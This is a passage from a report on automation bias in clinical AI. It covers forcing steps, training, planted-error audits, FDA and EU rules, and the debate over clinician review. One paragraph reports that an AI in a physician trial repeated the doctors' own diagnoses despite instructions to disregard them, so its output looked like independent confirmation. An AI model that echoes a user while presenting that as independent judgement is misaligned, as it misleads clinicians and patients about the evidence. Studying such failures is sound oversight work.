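Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person think. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the scored questions.

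Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table combines these three forcing designs.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

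The forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and they made no clear difference over all the questions. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chooses a design by staff preference could easily choose the less safe one.

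Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on which of their measures is used. The full task was to remove one ingredient and choose the best replacement. When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy on this task rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the second rise could be due to chance. On the first step alone, both groups improved by a similar amount.

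These were laypeople with little at stake. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a less encouraging experiment on a task closer to medicine, in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on them.

### Tests with clinicians

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw its findings from the start, and others saw them only after making a provisional decision. The radiologists who decided first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rated its advice as less useful.

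Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders for advice from a language model in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In the winter of 2024–25, they gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to compare its reasoning with the physician's and point out where the two disagreed. They randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis first and 43 to answer alone before consulting it.

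The physicians who first answered alone scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The 3-percentage-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

This study is a poor test of whether the order of work protects physicians against wrong advice. The AI scored 87% alone, so physicians were usually right to let it influence them, and the researchers did not plant any errors. Even so, when physicians consulted the AI second, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, though they rose in 36%. To find out which order is safer when the AI is wrong, researchers would have to compare the two orders on such cases, ideally using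 mistakes the AI made on its own.

Deciding first took longer in this trial. After Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, those who answered first spent 723 seconds on each case and the others spent 631. The extra minute and a half might be reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but a doctor who sees 20 such patients a day would need about another half an hour.

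The trial also found a problem that affects only AI that can read the clinician's answer. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in another 29 cases where the AI had not seen the physician's answer. The AI sometimes repeated the physician's ideas even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A doctor who entered "heart attack" might then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it was partly repeating her own diagnosis. Hospitals can prevent this by having the AI produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, while keeping that analysis hidden until she has answered.

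### Clinging to the first answer

A clinician who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. The radiologists in Fogliato's study seem to have done something similar. When they decided first and then disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

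The meal experiment gives a rough idea of what this could cost. Its averages imply that people picked the right ingredient in about 72% of the questions where the AI was right if they saw the advice at once, and in about 67% with a forcing design. That loss of 5 points may be no more than chance. If it is real, forcing raises total accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time:

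19 × e > 5 × (1 − e), so e > 5/24 ≈ 21%

Here e is the AI's error rate, and 19 is the gain in percentage points when the AI is wrong. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, the same effects would do net harm unless missing an error were at least 13 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. Missing an error about a torn aorta might be that harmful, but missing an error in most drug warnings would not be. So hospitals have a much better case for making clinicians decide first in a few kinds of high-risk decision than in every decision.

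Having the doctor decide first also doesn't help the patient if she and the software make the same mistake. She enters "heart attack", the software agrees, and she becomes more certain. It might help more to ask her to rule out a specific alternative, another forcing step that Buçinca and colleagues list. A question such as "Is the blood pressure the same in both arms?" would prompt her to check the evidence that matters.

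Over time, the first entry can become a formality. A doctor who must type something to unlock the advice can type "chest pain, cause unclear" for every patient. The trial by Everett and colleagues hints at how easily this might happen. Six of the 43 physicians in the group that answered first departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer. They did so even though they were volunteers in a single session, with a researcher on hand to help.

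A hospital could check whether clinicians are putting thought into their first answers by comparing those answers with final diagnoses. If the first answers become vaguer or less accurate over a year while the clinicians' final answers do not, the clinicians have probably stopped trying at the first step or become less skilled, though the comparison alone can't show which.

Some advice has to come before the clinician's own judgment to be useful. A sepsis warning would lose much of its value if a nurse had to record an opinion before seeing it. Prescribing alerts need no change, since they already appear after the prescriber has made a choice.

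### Training with the software's mistakes

A clinician who has used software for months without seeing it fail has only a vague idea of how it could go wrong. Training can show her some failures in advance. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this approach with 24 people in the Berlin spacecraft simulation. They warned some participants that the diagnostic aid could be wrong and let others encounter wrong diagnoses during training.

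Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning, but they still did not open all the readings they needed. The improvement fits the later Berlin experiment with 88 students, in which one early failure made students much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

Radiologists should practise on both false marks and missed findings, because experience with one kind of mistake may not help them catch the other. The Berlin students who had seen the aid miss faults were no better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses.

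Before turning on a new system, a hospital could have each clinician read 30 old cases with the software's advice and show them the right answer after each one. Ideally, the cases would include errors the system had made on that hospital's patients, such as missed findings and failures in groups for which it is unreliable. At three minutes a case, this would take each clinician an hour and a half, and some of it would need repeating after a major update.

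Such training could also make clinicians too suspicious. If 10 of the 30 cases contain errors, a clinician might conclude that the system is wrong a third of the time. The hospital should tell clinicians the true rate and explain that it chose the cases for teaching. No one has established how long the benefit lasts, because the Berlin participants used the aid for hours, not years.

Medical schools have begun trying related exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. But learning about AI's limits may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course.

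### Warnings, prompts and a second person

Hospitals may be tempted to rely on telling people to check because it costs almost nothing. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared students working alone with students in pairs and varied their instructions. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

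*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) repeated the comparison with professional pilots in a simulated cockpit. Two-person crews made the same kinds of errors as pilots flying alone. Neither training about automation bias nor on-screen prompts to verify automated information had an effect. Crews remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared, as single pilots had in the earlier study.

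Experiencing a failure seems to change people's behaviour more than being warned about one, at least in the laboratory. A clinician who has only been warned knows that some recommendation will eventually be wrong, but each correct one gives her another reason to think that this hasn't happened yet. However, the studies used different tasks and participants, and only the Berlin experiment directly compared experiencing failures with being warned about them.

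The result for crews is a reason to doubt that a second clinician will catch what the first one missed. If two doctors see the software's diagnosis, it may mislead both, and each may assume that the other has checked it. A second doctor who has not seen the software's output can judge the case independently of it, but the hospital then has to pay for another full reading.

### Making people answer for their decisions

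Accountability targets motive. If a clinician expects to have to justify her decision, skipping a check to save time becomes less attractive.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability on 181 participants in a simulated flight task. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. However, making people accountable for accuracy also tells them that accuracy is what matters. They may have checked more because they knew what to concentrate on, and a plain instruction might have worked as well. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that received the same emphasis on accuracy without having to justify anything.

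Formal accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues. Extra accountability may add little for clinicians because, like pilots, they already answer for their decisions and can face complaints, lawsuits and loss of their licence.

Asking doctors to justify their decisions could backfire if a hospital does so only when they reject a recommendation, because accepting wrong advice then becomes the easier choice to defend. A fairer system would pick some accepted recommendations at random and ask what evidence the doctor had looked at, though answering would take time and the doctor might remember checks she did not make.

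### Planting errors with known answers

Airport screeners face a similar problem, since almost every bag they see is harmless. Airports partly address it with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The screener finds out at once whether she caught the threat, and her employer can measure how often she does. A hospital could similarly test clinicians with wrong recommendations. This would break up long runs in which nobody notices an error, and the hospital could measure what share of errors clinicians catch, which it can't learn from ordinary records.

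Suppose a radiologist meets 20 planted errors in a year and catches 14. Her catch rate is 70%, but 20 cases are too few to measure it well. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives this 95% confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a clinician catches 14 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%, so she could be missing anywhere from about half of the errors to one in seven. If she caught 10 of 20 the next year, her measured rate would fall from 70% to 50%, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance, and it would be unjust to discipline her for it.

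A department can learn more by pooling its clinicians' results. If 40 clinicians each review five cases with planted errors and together catch 140 of the 200, the interval for the detection rate narrows to about 63% to 76%, or slightly wider because results from the same clinician tend to be similar. At three minutes a case, this would take ten hours of clinicians' time in total. The department could tell whether checking was working in general, but could not rank individual doctors.

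The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the hospital will overestimate how well its clinicians check. The safest source is the software's own past mistakes, if someone has collected them.

### Safety and consent

A hospital can plant an error by putting an old case with a known answer into the queue or by changing the software's advice about a patient waiting for care.

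Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed that old cases can be mixed into normal clinical work by slipping old mammograms into the workload of a breast clinic. Wrong advice on an old case can't harm a current patient, though each extra case takes time from real ones. The method works for scans and tissue slides, which clinicians read without meeting the patient, but not on a ward, where a nurse would notice that there was no patient.

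Changing the advice for a current patient is much riskier. Suppose a hospital plants 1,000 errors a year and clinicians accept 30% of them. The software then has to correct 300 false recommendations before anyone acts on them. If 1% of those corrections fail, three patients will receive care based on advice that the hospital knew was wrong. Clinicians might also start to treat real errors as tests, or lose time on a false warning while a patient gets sicker.

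Those patients would bear a risk mainly for the benefit of others, and few would expect it when they came in for treatment. A hospital would at least need approval from an ethics committee, and it would probably struggle to justify the practice in emergencies or without patients' consent when old cases would be enough.

Clinicians also have a stake in these tests, because testing whether they check AI recommendations is a form of surveillance. They could agree in advance to unannounced tests if the hospital promises to use individual results for feedback and not for punishment. Without such a promise, clinicians may put their effort into recognising the tests.

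Simulation avoids most of these problems. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers at Imperial College London tested 38 intensive care physicians in a physical simulation suite. The physicians gave written consent, were paid and took part for about an hour. But people who know they are being tested may be unusually alert, so although simulation is good for practice, it may not reliably show how well clinicians check AI recommendations during routine work.

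### Working without AI

Regular practice without AI is meant to protect the skills that clinicians need to catch its errors. Pilots are the usual model. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) points out that pilots keep practising manual landings although airliners rely heavily on automation. The comparison supports regular practice but doesn't show how much of it endoscopists or radiologists need.

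The simplest version is to turn the AI off one day a week, but if the AI works, endoscopists will miss more adenomas on those days. If it raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points, as in the meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite, an endoscopist who did 100 colonoscopies a year without it would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients than she would with it.

Whether this would preserve her skill is also uncertain. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their later examinations in the study without AI, far more than most hospitals would schedule. Their detection rate still fell, though the Japanese doctors' rate did not. If the Polish result reflects reduced effort rather than lost skill, turning the AI off may not be enough unless doctors also know how well they do without it.

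Hospitals can have clinicians work without the AI on recorded cases, so that no patient loses its benefit. A radiologist might read 20 old scans without it each month, with immediate feedback. This takes time away from other work and does not suit skills that need a patient in the room.

Health leaders disagree about which skills deserve this effort. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health wants hospitals to decide which ones clinicians must keep, because "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, remembers a similar fear about colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery who did not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. He says the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

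That took 15 to 20 years, and patients who had complications in the meantime still needed a surgeon with the old skill. His example is a good argument against preserving every skill forever, but a weaker one for letting a skill go before the technology has replaced it. Checking is also a special case because clinicians need the skill while the AI is working, not only when it is unavailable.

### Returning tasks at intervals

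Returning a task to a person during normal work is meant to bring their attention back before it drifts too far. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as a well-understood way of preventing complacency.

The details are less settled. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues had 40 students watch for automation failures, manage resources and keep a target aligned. The alignment task switched between manual and automatic. For half the students, their own brain activity, a rough sign of engagement, controlled the switching. Each of the others received a copy of another student's switching schedule. The two groups performed about equally well, although students prone to complacency understood the situation better when their own brain activity controlled the timing.

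Both groups got the task back at intervals, so this experiment tested how to time the switches, not whether switching helps. The task the students got back was also different from the one they had to monitor.

In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues found that students who had to switch on the automation themselves managed resources less well and reported a heavier workload than students who received the same schedule without choosing it. This gives hospitals a reason to set the schedule themselves instead of asking busy clinicians to decide when to work alone.

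In radiology, the software could hold back its marks on one scan in 20 until the radiologist had finished her reading, and then show them as a second check. The patient would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would get a steady record of unaided readings. Reading those scans properly would take time, but the radiologist arguably should have been spending that time already. The flight experiments don't show whether one scan in 20 would be enough to keep her attentive on the other 19.

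### Auditing agreement and overrides

Many hospitals already record how often clinicians accept or override software recommendations. The agreement rate is easy to calculate from these records, but it is a poor measure of whether clinicians are checking. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, a clinician who accepts them all has an agreement rate of 100%, while one who overrides only the 20 wrong ones has a rate of 98%.

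| Clinician (invented figures) | Recommendations overridden | Agreement | Wrong recommendations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| Checks carefully | 17 (12 wrong, 5 correct) | 98.3% | 12 of 20 |
| Overrides whatever makes extra work | 17 (almost all correct) | 98.3% | 0 or 1 of 20 |

The second and third clinicians have the same agreement rate, although one catches most of the errors and the other catches almost none. The first clinician's rate differs from theirs by less than two percentage points. All three would meet a hospital target of 98% agreement.

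Agreement also depends on how accurate the software is. If the software made only one error in 1,000 recommendations, the careful clinician would agree with it about 99.4% of the time. A rise from 98.3% to 99.4% could mean that the software had improved or that clinicians had stopped checking. Records of which evidence clinicians opened help somewhat, but clinicians can open evidence without taking it in, as the Berlin students did.

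The hospital has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can find out by having a second clinician judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's advice or the original clinician's decision. The sample must include recommendations that clinicians accepted, because an audit of overrides alone would find unnecessary overrides but miss the wrong recommendations that nobody caught.

Random samples are useful for measuring a system's errors but protect few patients from them. If a system makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases, an independent reading of 200 random cases will cover only about one of them. Independently reading the cases of the 500 patients in the high-risk group from the earlier example would cover 30. This requires more than twice as many readings, and someone has to resolve each disagreement. A hospital could do both, using a small random sample to find out where the software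 fails and the larger selected sample to catch its failures.

Planted errors are attractive despite their problems because auditing for natural errors means checking many cases. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers would have to reread about 1,000 cases to find 20 natural errors.

### What hospitals report doing

Hospitals' public accounts from 2026 mostly describe reviewing software and educating staff. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, and that its president of academic delivery fears AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Such a review can keep out a bad tool or delay one until trainees have learned the basics, but it does not make anyone check a tool's advice once it is in use.

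Premier Health in Ohio is teaching physicians how the algorithms behind their tools work and when they might fail, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ohio health system spreads AI literacy to physicians*. This could help doctors recognise patients for whom the software is unreliable. But it resembles the training about automation bias that made no difference to airline crews. The article gives no figures on whether physicians caught more errors afterwards.

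*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. This suggests that the concern has spread beyond researchers, but it is not evidence that the safeguards work.

The evidence is somewhat better for changing who receives the advice first. Sepsis Watch, an early-warning system, sends its output to a rapid response nurse, who reviews it and decides whether to alert the treating team. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients received antibiotics sooner with this approach. Someone whose job is to review the warnings may have more time to do so than a doctor interrupted during other work. But faster antibiotics don't show that the nurses caught false alarms, and a nurse who reviews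 only warnings will not find patients the system missed.

Recommendations go much further than these programmes. In *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues used a safety engineering method called bowtie analysis. It sets out the causes of a hazard on one side and its consequences on the other, with barriers against each. They propose measures for the software's design and later use, and leave it to future research to assess how well these work.

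Audits face a more practical obstacle. Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, told TechTarget in *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that models drift after a hospital installs them and that most organisations have no way to monitor them continuously. A hospital that doesn't know how often its software is wrong can't work out what share of the errors its clinicians catch.

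## Whether clinician review makes care safer

Few hospitals know what share of the software's errors their clinicians catch, but American and European lawmakers treat clinician review as a safeguard. In the United States, some software is not regulated as a medical device because clinicians are supposed to be able to judge its advice for themselves.

### The American exemption

Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device in the US, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require evidence about it before anyone can sell it. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for the exemption. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram trace. It must work from medical information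 such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision with recommendations. Its developer must also intend it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The table applies these conditions to some of FDA's own examples.

| Software | How FDA treats it | Reason |
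|---|---|---|
| Warns that two drugs interact | Not a device, if the prescriber can review the basis for the warning | It compares the patient's drugs with accepted sources |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | Only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Identifies possible heart attacks from electrocardiogram reports and blood tests | Device | It gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |
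| Measures a suspected nodule on a scan | Device | It analyses an image |

The software in the chest-pain example would therefore be a device, as would software that reads mammograms.

FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that Congress had not written. In January 2026, FDA said that it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley describes such software as outside the definition of a device, but under the new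 guidance it still fails one of the four conditions for that exclusion. FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules, and could reverse that choice without a change in the law.

One of FDA's examples is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. Most patients will have the probable disease, but a single diagnosis gives the clinician no hint of what else to consider for the few who don't. In Khanna's experiment, students shown two drugs did better than students shown one when the AI was wrong, but worse when it was right. This result gives only weak support to FDA's earlier preference for lists.

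Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency still considers urgency, but now does so when it asks whether a professional can review the software's advice independently. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble can benefit from the new policy, but FDA will continue to oversee a version that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

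FDA gives automation bias as a reason, and says it increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. Cooley objects that FDA supports this with a single conference paper from 2004. The criticism is fair, but there is now much better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice. The claim about urgency is less well supported. The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI more weight under a ten-second limit, but they did not switch from right answers to wrong ones more often.

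A larger problem is that the exemption depends on clinicians being able to review the advice, even if they never do. FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, training data and validation results in plain language, and point out missing patient information. This would help clinicians who already check the advice. But Lyell's medical students had a drug reference on the same screens as the alerts, and most still followed the incorrect alerts. Exempt software can reach hospitals without FDA assessing its accuracy, so the clinician's check matters more for this software than for software FDA has reviewed.

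### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

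Training about automation bias made no difference to Mosier's airline crews, so the evidence so far suggests that making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy. Article 14's duties to enable people to interpret and override the output may help more, depending on how developers meet them. The article does not require a person to approve every output, so clinicians could review only some cases.

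The AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, do not yet apply to AI in products such as medical devices. A law amending the Act moved their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

Systems already on the market by August 2028 will mostly be exempt from the rules unless their developers significantly change the design. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. A hospital could therefore keep using an older product for years without Article 14 applying to it.

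Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical AI. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers rejected a proposal to remove medical devices from the high-risk rules when they agreed the amendment. But a separate reform of the EU's device regulations, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would remove them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. The Commission could later write specific rules for medical AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee supports removing requirements that appear in both sets of laws, but wants rules on human oversight for health institutions that use high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could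 create new risks for patients, though its members earn money from independent testing.

### Liability for following or overriding advice

American courts usually decide malpractice cases by asking whether the doctor gave the care a reasonable doctor would have given. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that doctors face the least legal risk if they follow AI advice only when it agrees with standard care. Doctors who follow unusual advice and harm a patient may be liable even if the software is normally excellent. They have a much better defence if they reject correct advice in favour of standard care, although this may change if using AI becomes part of standard care.

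Jurors may be harder on a doctor who dismisses an AI's correct finding. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to accept the software's marks even when she thinks they are wrong.

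*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid lump with ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she will be in a difficult position if the lump turns out to be cancer. The law can therefore encourage clinicians to over-rely on AI in the cases where their judgement is supposed to protect the patient.

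Developers can be liable too. A new EU product liability directive explicitly covers software sold from December 2026, so an injured patient may be able to claim against the developer without proving negligence. The patient would still have to prove that the software was defective, and one wrong recommendation from a system that is usually right may not be enough to prove that.

### The argument against routine review

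The opinion article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) argues that clinician review will soon do more harm than good for some kinds of work. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla wrote it.

Emanuel and his co-authors claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering medical information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly and relying on it may weaken physicians' skills. They argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so physicians who step in to correct the AI's errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". According to Advisory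 Board (2026), they predict that AI will probably be ready to do some of this work by itself by 2030.

Two of the paper's authors could profit if hospitals and regulators agree with them. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, and Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which uses AI to help provide online care. This is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

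The best general evidence on whether human review helps comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination tended to beat both when the people were better. Most of the experiments were not about medicine, but they covered many kinds of decision.

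A physician who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results if the two make different mistakes and the physician can tell which of them is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes a study of common acute complaints in which raters judged 86% of the AI's decisions and 79% of the physicians' optimal or reasonable. In 111 of the cases where the two disagreed, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician's recommendation was worse in 71 of these cases and the AI's in 40.

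Always following the AI would leave 40 patients with the worse recommendation. Suppose a reviewer catches half of those, or 20. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, she improves on the AI as long as she wrongly rejects its recommendation in fewer than 20 (about 28%) of the other 71 cases. That could be achievable, but we can't tell from her overall accuracy whether she would manage it.

Defenders of clinician review have mostly responded to the claim that it makes decisions worse by raising other issues. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether a person with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. His question concerns what patients may want rather than the quality of decisions. epocrates raises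 the practical obstacles that insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician and that regulation and liability are both based on human supervision.

Emanuel accepts that these matters are unresolved, but he said in an interview that he wants health systems to start dealing with them now (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

### Physicians with AI and AI alone

An early trial seemed to support the argument strongly. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Physicians with only their usual resources scored 74%. Those who also had GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

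Later trials found much larger gains. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and follow-up. In Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 58 physicians who had taken a course on using language models. The table also includes Everett's trial of the two orders of work.

| Trial | Gain for physicians from having AI | AI alone, compared with physicians who had it |
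|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 2 points | About 14 points higher |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), treatment | 6.5 points | About the same |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis and next steps | 7 to 10 points | 2 to 5 points higher |
| Qazi and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 27.5 points | 11.5 points higher |

Physicians can clearly benefit from AI, so the 2024 result no longer represents the evidence. Training and better ways of presenting the advice may have helped, but the trials differed in too many ways to show which mattered. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in any of the trials. For written cases, this supports the JAMA article's first claim fairly well.

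This is weaker evidence that review does harm, because these physicians were solving cases with an AI they could question, ignore or misunderstand, not reviewing a finished decision. In a hospital where the AI's answer stood unless a physician objected, physicians might intervene less often and only with good reason. Researchers would have to test that arrangement directly and compare it with the AI alone.

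Software can also review clinicians' work. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025) analysed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. A language model read clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them about possible mistakes. Physicians who examined the records found that clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers didn't test the model alone, and OpenAI, which made the model, helped to run the study. But the study shows that clinicians can accept useful corrections during ordinary work, which the JAMA article gives little weight.

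### When radiologists discount good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examined why people may fail to benefit from a better adviser. About 180 radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

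The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Confident predictions made the radiologists more accurate, while uncertain ones made them less accurate. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence although both were based on the same image. Suppose a disease has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each estimate it at 60% because of the same faint shadow. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of about 69%. But both estimates rely on the same shadow, so the correct probability may still be close to 60%.

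Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. This is consistent with the evidence on automation bias, since people can give an adviser too little weight on average and still follow it in some cases where it is wrong. Either mistake can make a radiologist using AI perform worse than the AI alone. The radiologists in this experiment had little experience with the system, though, and might have learned to use it better over several months.

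### The MASAI trial

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

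In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. In 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the latest results in *The Lancet*, adding interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. A rise in interval cancers would suggest that the new arrangement was missing dangerous tumours.

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
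|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

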